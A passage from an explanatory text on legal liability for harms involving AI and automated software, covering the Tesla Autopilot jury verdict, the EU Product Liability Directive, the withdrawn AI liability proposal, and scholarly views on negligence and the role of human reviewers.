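Product liability concerns the maker of the technology. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. It found the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, 67% responsible. The verdict shows that a manufacturer can share liability with the person who was supposed to supervise its product. However, a jury verdict doesn't set a precedent, and Tesla said it would appeal.

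The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same even if someone else's mistake also contributed to the harm. If a hospital reviewer failed to catch a defective program's dangerous dose, the program's maker would therefore still owe the patient the same amount. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not lost earnings alone, so it would not help the suspended driver.

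The European Commission also proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove that a breach of duty caused an AI system to do harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Scholars disagree about how well negligence law can deal with errors involving AI. Andrew Selbst argued in 2020 that it fits AI poorly because users often can't foresee or recognize the errors they are supposed to prevent. If a reasonable reviewer would also have missed the error, the user wasn't negligent, and the victim may get nothing. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that lawmakers should regulate the whole system of people and software, and give the human reviewer a clear role and the means to perform it. A regulator could then act against an employer for an impossible workload before anyone was hurt, whereas a negligence claim requires harm.
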